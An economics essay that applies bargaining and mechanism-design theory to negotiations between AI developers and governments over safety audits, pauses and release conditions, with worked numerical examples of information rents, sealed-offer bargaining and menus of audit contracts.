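# Bargaining between AI developers and governments over safety terms under private information

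## The parties, the terms and what each side keeps hidden

Governments get many safety measures from AI developers by negotiation, because the law does not cover them or leaves the details open. The two sides bargain over audits, pauses and release conditions. Each has private information, meaning facts that it knows and the other does not, such as what a measure would cost it or whether it would carry out a threat. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of bargaining for about half a century, mostly between buyers and sellers, unions and employers, or states close to war. Much of their work applies to talks about AI safety, though some of it must be applied with care.

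In an imaginary case, a government agency asks a company to let outside auditors examine a new model before it goes on sale. The company's managers have privately agreed that they would accept a three-week audit and refuse an eight-week one, but they tell the agency that any delay would be ruinous. The agency's officials have asked for eight weeks but would accept two, and they have not decided what they would do if the company refused. Both sides would accept an audit of two or three weeks, but neither knows this, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

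### Audits, pauses and conditions on release

An audit, or testing access, lets outsiders examine a model or the company's controls over it. In June 2026 OpenAI said it would comply with a voluntary executive order and let the US government review its models before release, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). Officials were by then pressing Meta to share its models too, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). In December six companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

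An audit takes up the developer's staff time, may reveal trade secrets to the auditors, and may uncover something that delays the launch. A stricter audit usually costs more to pass. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a mathematical model of a regulator who bars any system below a safety threshold, assumes that the developer's cost rises with every increase in compliance. The government gains evidence that does not come from the developer's own account.

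A pause temporarily stops training or deployment. It costs the developer more each week, as customers move to rivals and expensive computers sit idle. The government gains time to test the model or to warn the people whose systems it might attack, though how much this helps depends on how officials use the time.

Release conditions determine who may use a model and when. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving access customer by customer. A developer in that position loses income from customers still waiting for access, while the government limits how many people can misuse the model in its first weeks.

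Developers dislike some of these terms more than others, and one may offer a deeper audit to avoid a pause. In an October 2026 letter to California's governor, Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. It opposed any requirement to build a "kill switch" for whole models and proposed narrower steps, such as disabling one misbehaving agent or cutting off one customer. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* describes the letter.

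### Which government

Several kinds of government body negotiate with developers, and their powers differ. A regulator can fine a company or withhold a permit if a statute allows it. A legislature can change the rules for everybody, but slowly, and no single member can promise the result. A law officer, such as a state attorney general, can sue under existing laws. A buyer, such as a defence ministry, can give its contract to another company, but then it has to do without the first company's product.

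These powers also determine what each negotiator can offer. A transfer is anything of value that one side gives in return for a safety term, such as money, a contract, faster approval or relief from liability. A purchasing office can offer a contract, but the developer needs the legislature for liability relief. Officials in one part of government cannot always bind another. The GPT-5.6 request came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI could satisfy both and still face demands from Congress or a state.

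### What the developer may hide

Developers know more than regulators about what compliance would cost them. AI providers typically keep their datasets, model designs, weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training methods to themselves, according to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), and trade-secret protection often keeps them from regulators as well. The regulator has to judge compliance by putting questions to the finished model, and carries the burden of proving a breach. It will also struggle to tell whether an audit would take the company's engineers two weeks or ten. Some of the missing information is basic. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a rule that would make developers disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

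The cost of delay to a developer depends on when the delay happens. When Anthropic wrote to California's governor, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A month's pause just before a listing might cost a company far more than a month's pause a year later, but only its managers and bankers could estimate how much more.

A developer also has its own evidence about risk, such as internal test results, near misses and the doubts of its staff, and it knows how willing it is to sue or move work abroad. Companies state their positions publicly, as Anthropic did in its letter, but a letter takes little effort to write. A company that would accept a kill-switch rule has the same reason to oppose it in public as a company that would fight it in court.

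### What the government may hide

Officials know better than the developer how much they want the term, and their budgets give only an ambiguous hint. The Commerce Department's testing centre for AI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. To a developer, this could mean that Washington puts a low value on testing, or it could equally reflect a slow budget process and a run of resignations while officials elsewhere in the administration care a great deal about testing.

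Enforcement hurts the government politically, and the government knows better than the developer how much, so the developer can't be sure whether a threat is real. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and the Commerce Department later lifted the order. In September senators were debating a power to block the release of unsafe models, but Congress left for its pre-election break without acting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making the voluntary accord that the six companies had signed legally binding. A company's lawyers could read this record as proof that Washington will act or that it backs down.

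A government that buys AI systems may also know which rival suppliers exist, what they charge and which terms they would accept. A developer may wrongly believe it is irreplaceable, and the government has no reason to correct it while a bluff about competitors might still work.

### A small example

Suppose an audit would be worth $50 million to the government and would cost the developer either $20 million or $40 million. The developer knows which. Economists call each possible version of a party a type, so this developer is either a low-cost type or a high-cost type. If the talks fail, the developer releases the model without an audit, and neither side gains or loses anything.

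A party's walk-away point is the worst deal it would accept rather than have no agreement. The low-cost developer needs a transfer of at least 20, the high-cost developer needs at least 40, and the government will give no more than 50. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to no agreement.

Each party's walk-away point depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if the talks fail. If failure would bring a lawsuit that costs the developer 10, the least the developer will accept falls by 10. If the government has its own test worth 15, the most it will pay for the audit falls by 15.

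| Case (millions of dollars) | Least the developer accepts | Most the government gives | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost developer | 20 | 50 | 20 to 50 |
| High-cost developer | 40 | 50 | 40 to 50 |
| High-cost developer facing a lawsuit | 30 | 50 | 30 to 50 |
| High-cost developer; government has its own test | 40 | 35 | none |

An agreement is efficient if no other outcome would be better for one party and no worse for the other, given the true costs and benefits. In the first three cases the efficient outcome is to hold the audit, and the size of the transfer only determines how the parties split the gain. In the last case the efficient outcome is no audit, because the government's own test yields 15 and the audit would yield only 10 after costs.

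In the simple version, without the lawsuit or the test, any transfer between 40 and 50 would secure the audit from either type. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, make the general point that when both parties know a gain exists whatever the hidden values are, a single fixed price inside the known range is enough to secure a deal. But the government may not want to pay 40. If it thinks the two types equally likely and can make only one offer, offering 40 brings a sure gain of 10. Offering 20 brings a gain of 30 half the time, or 15 on average (assuming that a developer accepts when it breaks even). So it offers 20, and half the time it loses an audit that both sides could have gained from.

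*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off, in which demanding more favourable terms raises the risk of refusal. The trade-off arises here even though everyone knows that a deal is possible. If the parties cannot be sure of that, no voluntary procedure can always reach the efficient result, as a 1983 theorem shows. A government that can impose terms can also offer a menu of options from which different types of developer choose differently.

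In the arithmetic, a transfer is worth exactly as much to the developer as it costs the government. This is true of cash, but faster approval may be worth millions to a company and take an agency a few days' work, which widens the bargaining range. A contract for a product the agency does not need narrows it.

### Hidden costs and hidden dangers

In that example, the developer's secret concerned only its own costs, so the audit was worth 50 to the government whichever type of developer it faced. A developer's private evidence about danger also affects what the term is worth to the government.

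Suppose the government wants to buy a three-month pause. The pause would cost the developer between 0 and $100 million, with every figure equally likely, and only the developer knows the actual cost. Suppose also that more capable models are both more profitable and more dangerous, so that a pause is always worth one and a half times as much to the government as it costs the developer. Both sides then know that the pause is worth buying, whatever it costs. If the developer's private information were only about its own cost, and not also about the pause's value to the government, that knowledge would be enough to make an efficient deal possible.

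Suppose the government offers 60 for a pause. A developer accepts only if the pause would cost it 60 or less, and the average cost among those who accept is 30. On average, the government pays 60 for a pause worth 45 to it. Offering less does not help, because an offer of 20 gets pauses worth 15 on average. The developers with the most capable models, whose pauses matter most, refuse. Acceptance is therefore evidence that a developer's model is one of the less capable ones, and a government that understands this makes no offer.

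The structure matches George Akerlof's used-car market, in which the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not. Ausubel and colleagues show that in this uniform case, no voluntary arrangement produces any trade unless the buyer values the object at least twice as much as the seller does. In *Bargaining with Interdependent Values*, Deneckere and Liang (2006) let an uninformed buyer make repeated offers and found that when full efficiency is impossible, repeated offers can do worse than a single round.

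How far this applies to AI depends on whether more dangerous models are also more profitable, and that assumption could easily be false. A company that has seen alarming test results may fear lawsuits after the launch, so it may lose little by pausing. Companies would then be most willing to pause their most dangerous models, and quick agreement to a pause would be a warning sign. Officials may have no idea which pattern holds, in which case they cannot infer anything from a company's answer.

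Governments can hold evidence of this kind too. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to misuse a model. When the National Cyber Director's office asks for a staggered release, the developer might reasonably wonder whether the request is based on evidence the developer hasn't seen or only on general nervousness.

Legal strength works in a similar way. If the government's lawyers know that its power to block a release would not survive in court, that fact lowers the government's prospects in a lawsuit and raises the developer's. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) draws the corresponding distinction for states on the brink of war. When each state is unsure only of what fighting would cost the other, some bargaining procedures avoid war altogether. When they are unsure who would win, and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure that relies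 on voluntary agreement carries some risk of war. The result on costs should be applied to audits with caution. War always destroys something in the model, so some peaceful settlement is always better for both states, whereas some audits cost more than they are worth.

### Efficient for two, bad for others

Efficiency in this sense counts only gains and losses to the developer and the government. The government could offer the high-cost developer, whose audit costs 40 and is worth 50, a cap on its liability instead of money. If the cap is worth 45 to the developer, the developer comes out 5 ahead, and the agency gets an audit worth 50 without spending any of its budget. But if the cap deprives people whom the model later harms of 60 in compensation, the public gains 50 from the audit and still ends up 10 worse off.

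Rival firms can lose as well. A large developer may be glad to accept a $20 million audit if the government requires it of every developer, since a start-up may be unable to pay for it. Some of that burden may be justified, because a small company's model can be dangerous too. But the large developer would have a reason to accept the expensive audit even if a cheaper one would catch the same faults.

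A government negotiator's interests can also differ from the public's. The Associated Press found that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre prominence and money. If the critics are right, that office and a developer could reach an agreement that suits them both but leaves the public with a worse test. In the liability example, an official who rejected the cap would end talks from which both parties stood to gain, but would leave the public 10 better off.

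## Why a voluntary audit deal can fail when both sides would gain

In the earlier example, a fixed transfer of $45 million would have secured the $50 million audit from either type of developer, because everyone knew that the audit was worth more than it cost. Officials and developers will often not know this. The audit's value to the government and its cost to the developer may each be high or low, and when the cost exceeds the value, there should be no audit. The two sides then need a procedure that leads to an audit only when it is worth more than it costs, and always when it is. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions no voluntary procedure can do this every time.

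### The theorem and its conditions

Myerson and Satterthwaite wrote about a seller, a buyer and one object. In an audit deal the developer is the seller and the government is the buyer. Call the audit's value to the government *v* and its cost to the developer *c*, with the transfer as the price. The theorem applies when all of these conditions hold:

- Each side knows its own figure and has only a probability distribution for the other's. The two figures are independent, so neither gives any clue to the other, and learning the other side's figure would not change one's own.
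- The range of possible values overlaps the range of possible costs, and every figure within each range has some chance of being the true one.
- Participation is voluntary. Each type, knowing its own figure but not the other side's, must expect to do at least as well under the procedure as without it.
- The procedure is incentive compatible, which means that no type gains by pretending to be another.
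- There is no outside subsidy, so the developer receives only what the government pays.
- Both sides are risk neutral. They care about their average gain, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them however many they have.

The pause in the earlier example does not meet the first condition, because the developer's secret affected what the pause was worth to the government. An ordinary audit of a company's security controls might come closer to meeting it.

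### Why honesty costs too much

The proof begins by reducing all bargaining procedures to one kind, in which a coordinator privately asks both sides for their true figures. For any procedure, whatever its offers and deadlines, the coordinator can work out what the two sides would have done if each bargained as well as it could, and then carry out the result. Neither side gains by lying to the coordinator, because a side that did could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original talks. The proof therefore only has to show that no procedure with honest reports is efficient. Economists call this reduction the revelation principle, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* uses it for rules that a regulator designs.

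Next, the procedure must ensure that neither side gains by lying about its cost or value. A developer whose audit would cost $40 million could claim a cost of $41 million. It would then get whatever a developer with a $41 million cost gets, and save $1 million whenever the audit went ahead. To prevent this, the procedure must leave the developer with the $40 million cost better off than the one with the $41 million cost, by about $1 million multiplied by the probability of an audit. The same holds between $41 million and $42 million, and so on up to the highest possible cost. These steps add up to the developer's information rent, the gain it keeps because the government cannot see its true cost. The government also gets an information rent, because it could value the audit at $60 million and claim $59 million.

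The rents depend only on how often each type gets a deal, which efficiency determines. All efficient procedures with honest reports therefore give each type the same expected gain, apart from a fixed sum that every type of that party pays or receives, so it is enough to examine one procedure. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, examine one that pays each side according to what it adds to the joint gain, then check whether there is enough money to cover the payments.

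Suppose the government tells a coordinator what the audit is worth to it, *v*, and the developer reports what the audit would cost it, *c*. If *v* is larger than *c*, the audit goes ahead, the government pays *c* and the developer receives *v*. Neither side can gain by lying, because its price depends only on the other's report, and a lie could only make it miss a good deal or accept a bad one. But the coordinator pays out more than it takes in, and the shortfall, *v* − *c*, equals the entire gain from the audit.

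The coordinator can't cover this with an entry fee. A developer with a cost of 100 and a government with a value of 0 gain nothing from the procedure, so any fee would make them refuse to take part. Exempting only those types would not work either, because others would pretend to be them.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also give the expected shortfall for any pair of ranges. It is the probability that the cost is below *t* times the probability that the value is above *t*, integrated over every price *t* from the lowest possible value to the highest possible cost. Both probabilities are positive where the ranges overlap, so overlapping ranges always produce an expected shortfall.

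### An audit worth anything from 0 to 100

Now let *v* and *c* be independent, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to $100 million. The audit is worth more than it costs in half of all pairs, and the average gap in those pairs is $33.3 million. Full efficiency, meaning an audit in exactly those pairs, would yield an expected gain of $16.7 million (half of $33.3 million).

A developer with cost *c* would get a deal with probability (100 − *c*)/100. Adding up the steps from *c* to 100 gives it a rent of (100 − *c*)²/200, which averages 16.7 over all costs. The government's rent is *v*²/200, which also averages 16.7. Honest, efficient trade would therefore require average rents totaling 33.3, but the average gain from trade is only 16.7, so an outsider would have to supply the other 16.7.

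In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple procedure that two parties can use without an outsider. The government and the developer each submit a sealed offer. If the government's bid is at least as high as the developer's asking price, the audit goes ahead at the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise there is no deal.

Suppose the developer's asking price rises in a straight line with its cost, starting from some lowest price *L*. Consider a government that raises its bid *b* slightly. It pays half of the increase in every deal that it would have won anyway, which means every deal with an asking price between *L* and *b*. It also wins some new deals at the margin, each worth *v* − *b*. At the best bid these effects balance:

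*v* − *b* = (*b* − *L*)/2, so *b* = (2/3)*v* + *L*/3.

The developer's problem is the mirror image. If *H* is the highest bid that any government makes, the best asking price *a* satisfies

*a* − *c* = (*H* − *a*)/2, so *a* = (2/3)*c* + *H*/3.

The lowest asking price comes from a developer with no costs, so *L* = *H*/3. The highest bid comes from a government with a value of 100, so *H* = 66.7 + *L*/3. Solving these two equations gives *L* = 25 and *H* = 75. The government bids (2/3)*v* + 8.3 and the developer asks for (2/3)*c* + 25.

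The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 25. With *v* = 80 and *c* = 40, the government bids 61.7, the developer asks for 51.7, and they settle at 56.7. With *v* = 60 and *c* = 40, the government bids 48.3, the developer asks for 51.7, and they miss a joint gain of 20 because there is no deal. The government bid below *v* and the developer asked for more than *c*, each by the amount that served it best on average, so neither made a mistake.

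To get the overall figures, picture all pairs of *v* and *c* as points in a square with sides of 100. The pairs that lead to a deal fill a triangle with two sides of 75, which is 28% of the square. The average gap in that triangle is 50, so the expected gain is 14.1, or 84% of the full 16.7. Two cruder procedures do worse:

| Procedure | Pairs with a deal | Expected gain (millions of dollars) | Share of the full gain |
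|---|---|---|---|
| Audit whenever *v* exceeds *c* (impossible without a subsidy) | 50% | 16.7 | 100% |
| Sealed offers, split the difference | 28% | 14.1 | 84% |
| One take-it-or-leave-it offer from the government, which offers *v*/2 | 25% | 12.5 | 75% |
| Fixed transfer of 50, which either side may refuse | 25% | 12.5 | 75% |

Sealed offers lose 44% of the worthwhile audits but only 16% of the possible gain, because the audits that don't happen are the ones with the smallest gaps, about 12 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that in this example no voluntary procedure without a subsidy has a higher expected gain.

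The 84% depends on both sides using these rules. If every developer asked for 100 and every government bid 0, they would never reach a deal, and neither side could do better by changing only its own offer. Researchers use laboratory experiments to test how people bid.

### When efficiency becomes possible again

When the ranges of value and cost do not overlap, a fixed transfer between them is enough, as in the earlier example. The parties need only a minimum for the value and a maximum for the cost, and they might cap the cost by limiting the audit to a set number of staff days. If the ranges overlap slightly, the theorem applies again, but the loss may be small. For example, if values run from 45 to 145 and costs from 0 to 50, with every figure equally likely, a fixed transfer of 50 fails only when the value is below 50, and it secures about 98% of the possible gain.

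Bargaining can also be efficient when each side has only a few possible types. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example which, rescaled for an audit, has a cost of either 10 or 40 and a value of either 0 or 30, with all four combinations equally likely. If either side may refuse a transfer of 20, the audit happens only when the value is 30 and the cost is 10, which is the only case where the value exceeds the cost. The cost could be low for a developer that already has a secure room for outside testers and high for one that would have to build it.

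Having few types isn't always enough, though. Suppose the developer's cost is 0 or 80 and the government's value is 20 or 100, with all four pairs equally likely. An audit is worthwhile in three of the four pairs, and the average gain over all four is 35. A developer with no costs could claim a cost of 80 and still get a deal half the time, so it needs a rent of 40 to be honest. A government with a value of 100 needs 40 for the same reason. Each of these types occurs half the time, so the expected rents total 40, which is more than the 35 available.

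The theorem assumes that the developer's cost is independent of the government's value. But a larger model might both cost more to audit and worry officials more. Reny and McAfee (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mecanism Design*, argue that the rents in most such models are a by-product of assuming independence. When the cost and the value are related, a side bet can make a party lose money by lying.

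Suppose an audit costs the developer 20 or 40, and the government values it highly in 30% of the cases where it costs 20 and in 70% of the cases where it costs 40. A developer that claims a cost of 40 must accept a bet in which it receives 30 if the government values the audit highly and pays 70 if not. An honest developer breaks even on the bet on average. A developer whose true cost is 20 expects to lose 40, more than the 20 it could gain by lying.

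The bet is hard to imagine in a real audit agreement. An honest developer would face a 30% chance of paying out $70 million, and both sides would have to agree on the probabilities. If the government collected that money, it would also have a motive to understate its own interest. Reny and McAfee show that two-person bargaining nevertheless has an efficient solution under certain conditions on how the figures are related. Other relationships between the figures make the problem worse. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) lists a result that, if the figures can be related in any way, no procedure in which the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays can guarantee any fixed share of the possible gain.

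Outside money from a foundation or an industry fund could cover the shortfall, and the payment rule from the proof would then deliver every worthwhile audit. In the uniform example, the funder would spend 16.7 on average to raise the gain from audits from 14.1 to 16.7. Most of its money would enrich the developer and the government, but a funder might still accept this if the audits protected many people whom neither negotiator counts. Money from the national treasury might not qualify as outside money, because the agency's negotiators may treat it as their own. A profit-seeking middleman would make matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that it would arrange a deal only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 50, which happens in one pair out of eight.

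Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but some types expect to lose by taking part in them. A developer and an agency could both accept such a procedure if they signed before either knew its own figure, perhaps before the developer had designed the model, because each would expect to gain on average. A developer that later discovered a high cost would want to leave, so the agreement would have to make leaving expensive. A government with the power to impose terms does not need the developer's consent.

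So far we have assumed that no audit happens if talks fail, so the developer in effect owns the whole decision. A default between audit and no audit would be more like shared ownership. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who jointly own an asset and must decide which of them keeps it. It shows that an efficient voluntary procedure exists if no partner's share is too large. With two partners and uniform values, the larger share can be as high as 79%.

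In the audit case, suppose the law already requires half of what the government wants, and that half an audit is worth *v*/2 and costs *c*/2. A government with a high value would like to buy the other half, while one with a low value would rather accept money to waive the half it has. A government with a middling value doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling, so it has little reason to shade its report in either direction. The rents shrink because it needs no compensation for being honest.

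Cramton and colleagues also describe a bidding game that works here. Each side submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder decides whether the audit happens and pays the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium the government bids *v*²/200 and the developer bids *c*²/200. With *v* = 80 and *c* = 40, the bids are 32 and 8, so the government gets the full audit and pays 24. Its net gain is 56, compared with 40 under the default, and the developer's loss falls from 20 to 16. Some individual outcomes are worse than the default for one side. With *v* = 40 and *c* = 60, the developer pays the government 10 to avoid the audit, but the default half audit was worth 20 to the government. Still, every type gains on average, and an audit takes place only when it is worth more to the government than the developer loses from it.

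Making a full audit the default would be no better than making no audit the default, since the decision would then belong entirely to the government and the developer would have to pay it to waive the audit. Figueroa and Skreta cite a broader result by Segal and Whinston, that efficiency is possible when the default equals the average efficient outcome. In the uniform example, that default is an audit half the time.

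I would not rely heavily on this case in practice, because two of its assumptions may not hold. Half an audit may be worth much less than half of a full one if the serious faults turn up only at the end. An agency that accepted money to waive a safety duty would also face strong objections, and perhaps a court case.

**Bargaining over more than one thing.** Developers and governments often discuss an audit and a release date together. Figueroa and Skreta find that whether combining items helps depends on how the items fit together and who controls them. If one side controls both and the items are complements, meaning each is worth more with the other, efficiency remains impossible. This might describe a government that wants an audit mainly because it could delay the launch if the auditors found something. If the items are substitutes, an efficient deal can become possible, though the model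 allows an owner to be better off holding one item than both. When each side controls one item, the pattern reverses and complements help.

Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however rich it is. They show that efficient trade is then possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. A start-up short of cash may fit their model better than a trillion-dollar company.

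### How much is lost

The theorem rules out a guarantee of efficiency, but it does not imply that most deals fail or that most of the gain is lost. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that when the two figures are independent, the best voluntary procedure always captures at least half of the full gain, though for some distributions it captures barely more. The best procedure is often complicated, and it depends on the exact distributions, which real negotiators do not know.

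Setting a fixed price takes much less information. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the median cost is below the median value, at most half of the gains from trade are lost. Babaioff and colleagues explain that without some condition like this, a fixed price may capture almost none of the gains. This could happen with audits if most models were harmless and expensive to examine while a few were extremely dangerous, since no single price would suit both kinds.

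Large markets come close to full efficiency. Cramton and colleagues report a calculation by Gresik and Satterthwaite in which six buyers and six sellers with uniformly distributed values realise more than 99% of the possible gains from trade. A government can't make much use of this, because an audit of one company's model is no substitute for an audit of another's.

Talks can also fail when no deal would have benefited both sides. In the uniform example with sealed offers, 72% of pairs end without a deal. In about 70% of those cases, the audit would have cost more than it was worth, so the parties were right to walk away. To show that a particular pair missed a good agreement, an observer would need evidence of what the audit was worth to the government and what it would have cost the developer.

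## What changes when the government can impose terms

When a legislature makes an audit compulsory, the developer loses its right to refuse, but it still knows what the audit would cost it, and the officials who write the rule still have to guess. They may demand too shallow an audit from a company that could easily bear a deeper one, or an audit so deep that the company gives up the model or moves it abroad.

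The government is still in an easier position than in the voluntary deals the theorem covers. When it writes the terms itself, it needs no incentive to reveal honestly how much it values the audit, so only the developer must still receive an information rent.

### Regulating a firm with unknown costs

Economists worked out this problem for companies such as electricity and water suppliers. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) considered a regulator who sets a price and a subsidy for each cost a monopoly might report, then asks it to report its costs. The regulator wants to maximise a weighted sum of the consumers' gains and the firm's profit. The scheme must ensure that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting, which are again the conditions of voluntary participation and incentive compatibility.

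This regulator cannot force the firm to operate at a loss, but it has the final say on the terms. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, explain that economists usually assume the regulator makes a single offer and the interaction ends if the firm rejects it. They add that economists assume this more for technical convenience than for realism.

In the standard version of the model, the best policy sets a price above unit cost for every firm except the one with the lowest possible cost, as summarised in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022). The higher price reduces how much the firm sells. A firm that exaggerates its unit cost profits from the lie on every unit it sells, so the regulator can make lying less attractive by having firms that report high costs sell less. The same reasoning applies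 to quality. *Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information* extends the model to a firm that chooses the quality of its product, and finds that both quantity and quality are lower when the regulator does not know the costs. The depth of an audit can play the same role as quantity or quality.

### A menu of two audits

Suppose an audit of depth *q* is worth 20*q* − *q*² to the government, in millions of dollars, so the first unit of depth adds 19 and the tenth adds 1. The audit costs the developer either 4*q* or 8*q*, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which.

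If the government knew the developer's cost, it would choose the depth with the largest joint gain and pay the developer what the audit cost. For the low-cost developer, the joint gain is 16*q* − *q*², which is largest at a depth of 8. The audit is worth 96 and costs 32, so the government nets 64. For the high-cost developer, the best depth is 6, where the audit is worth 84 and costs 48, so the government nets 36. The government's average net gain is 50.

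Now suppose the government offers these two contracts without knowing the developer's cost. The low-cost developer can take the contract meant for the high-cost type, spend 24 on an audit of depth 6, collect 48 and keep 24. To make the contract for depth 8 equally attractive, the government would have to pay the low-cost developer 56 instead of 32. That would leave the government with 40 from the low-cost type and 36 from the high-cost type, or 38 on average.

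The government can do a little better by making the high-cost contract less tempting to a low-cost developer. If that contract has a depth of *h* and pays 8*h*, a low-cost developer who takes it keeps 4*h*. Each unit the government cuts from *h* therefore saves it 4 in rent when the developer is low-cost. When the developer is high-cost, a small cut loses joint gains at a rate of 12 − 2*h*. The two types are equally likely, so the best depth is 4, where 12 − 2*h* equals 4.

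The best menu therefore offers 48 for an audit of depth 8, or 32 for an audit of depth 4. These are the developer's gains from each choice:

| Type of developer | Depth 8 for 48 | Depth 4 for 32 | No audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| High-cost | −16 | 0 | 0 |

Neither type gains by choosing the other's contract, so the menu is incentive compatible. The low-cost developer is indifferent between the two contracts, but a slightly higher payment for the deeper audit would make it strictly prefer that one. Neither type does worse than with no audit. The government nets 48 from the low-cost type and 32 from the high-cost type, or 40 on average. This is 10 less than it would net if it knew the developer's cost. Of that 10, 8 is the average rent (the low-cost developer receives 16, half the time) and 2 is the average loss from auditing the high-cost developer too lightly.

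The government still gets an audit from the high-cost developer, though a shallower one, whereas in the opening example the audit was all or nothing.

The menu works only if the government sticks to it. Once a developer has chosen depth 4, the government will infer that its costs are high and that two more units of depth would be worth 20 and cost only 16. But if the government is known to reopen contracts for such gains, the low-cost developer will also choose depth 4 and wait for the better offer. A similar problem arises when contracts are repeated. A developer who chooses depth 8 this year reveals its low cost, and next year the government could pay it 32 for the same audit and leave it no rent. To prevent this, the government would need a commitment, such as a multi-year contract that its successors cannot easily rewrite.

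The best menu also depends on how likely a developer is to have low costs. If only one developer in five had low costs, the shallower audit would have a depth of 5.5. If three in four did, the best menu would have no contract for high-cost developers, because offering one would create more rent than their audits were worth. Officials dealing with a handful of AI companies have very little evidence for estimating that probability. Guo and Shmaya (2025) look for a policy that works fairly well for regulators in this position, whatever the firm's costs turn out to be.

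### How much the developer's profit should count

The government in this example gave the developer's profit no weight. If it valued a dollar of profit at 50 cents, the shallower audit would have a depth of 5. If it valued profit as highly as its own money, the depth would be 6, as with known costs, and the low-cost developer would still collect a rent, but the government would not count that rent as a loss.

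Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. Armstrong and Sappington explain that Laffont and Tirole's regulator cares as much about the firm's profit as about consumers, but raising money through taxes does damage because people work less or spend effort on avoidance. The survey cites Laffont's estimate of about 30 cents of damage per dollar raised in developed countries. At that rate, the audit depths in the example would be 7.4 and 4.8 if the government knew the costs, and 7.4 and 4.2 if it did not. The damage from taxes makes both audits shallower, and the government's ignorance of the costs makes the high-cost developer's audit shallower still.

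Laffont and Tirole also let the regulator see the firm's accounts, though not how hard the firm worked to keep its costs down. The regulator then offers a choice between a fixed sum, which suits an efficient firm, and reimbursement of part of the actual costs, which suits an inefficient one. An agency could make the same offer for an audit if the developer's accounts separated the cost of the audit from the cost of its engineers' other work.

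Real agencies rarely have all the bargaining power. Armstrong and Sappington mention an alternative by Inderst in which a firm that rejects the regulator's offer can sometimes make a final offer. If the developer in the example had a one-in-four chance of making that offer, it would ask for the entire joint gain. The high-cost type would therefore reject any government offer that gave it a gain of less than 9, and the low-cost type would reject any that gave it less than 16. The government would keep the same two depths but pay 9 more for each, and its average net gain would fall from 40 to 31.

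### Mandates without payment

Governments often cannot pay developers to comply. European Union law tightly restricts state aid to companies, and Amador and Bagwell note that regulators often have no authority to tax or subsidise the firms they oversee. Without payments, a menu of audits is useless, because every developer will choose the shallowest audit, whatever its own costs. The European Union's code of practice for AI offers developers a different kind of choice, with legal and administrative inducements instead of payments.

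If the government can only issue one rule for all developers, it should base the rule on their average cost, which is 6 per unit of depth. The best uniform depth is 7, where the audit is worth 91 and costs 42 on average, for a total surplus of 49. This depth is one unit too shallow for the low-cost developer and one too deep for the high-cost developer, but each error reduces the surplus by only 1. The total is slightly higher than the 48 under the paid menu. However, the developer now bears the whole cost of the audit, which is 28 if it is low-cost and 56 if it is high-cost.

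If the government may charge fees, it can recover the last 1 of surplus. It could require an audit of depth 8 and let a developer reduce it to 6 for a fee of 12. The high-cost developer would pay the fee, since 48 plus 12 is less than 64. The low-cost developer would not, since 24 plus 12 is more than 32. Each type ends up with the right depth, and the surplus is 50. Developers of both types lose money under this scheme, so neither would agree to it voluntarily. In this case, the government's legal power does help it learn the developer's cost.

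| Policy | Depth for low-cost and high-cost developer | Government's average net gain | Developer's average gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known costs, government pays the cost | 8 and 6 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Best paid menu | 8 and 4 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Mandate of depth 7 | 7 and 7 | 91 | −42 | 49 |
| Depth 8, or depth 6 with a fee of 12 | 8 and 6 | 96 | −46 | 50 |
| Mandate of depth 5 | 5 and 5 | 75 | −30 | 45 |

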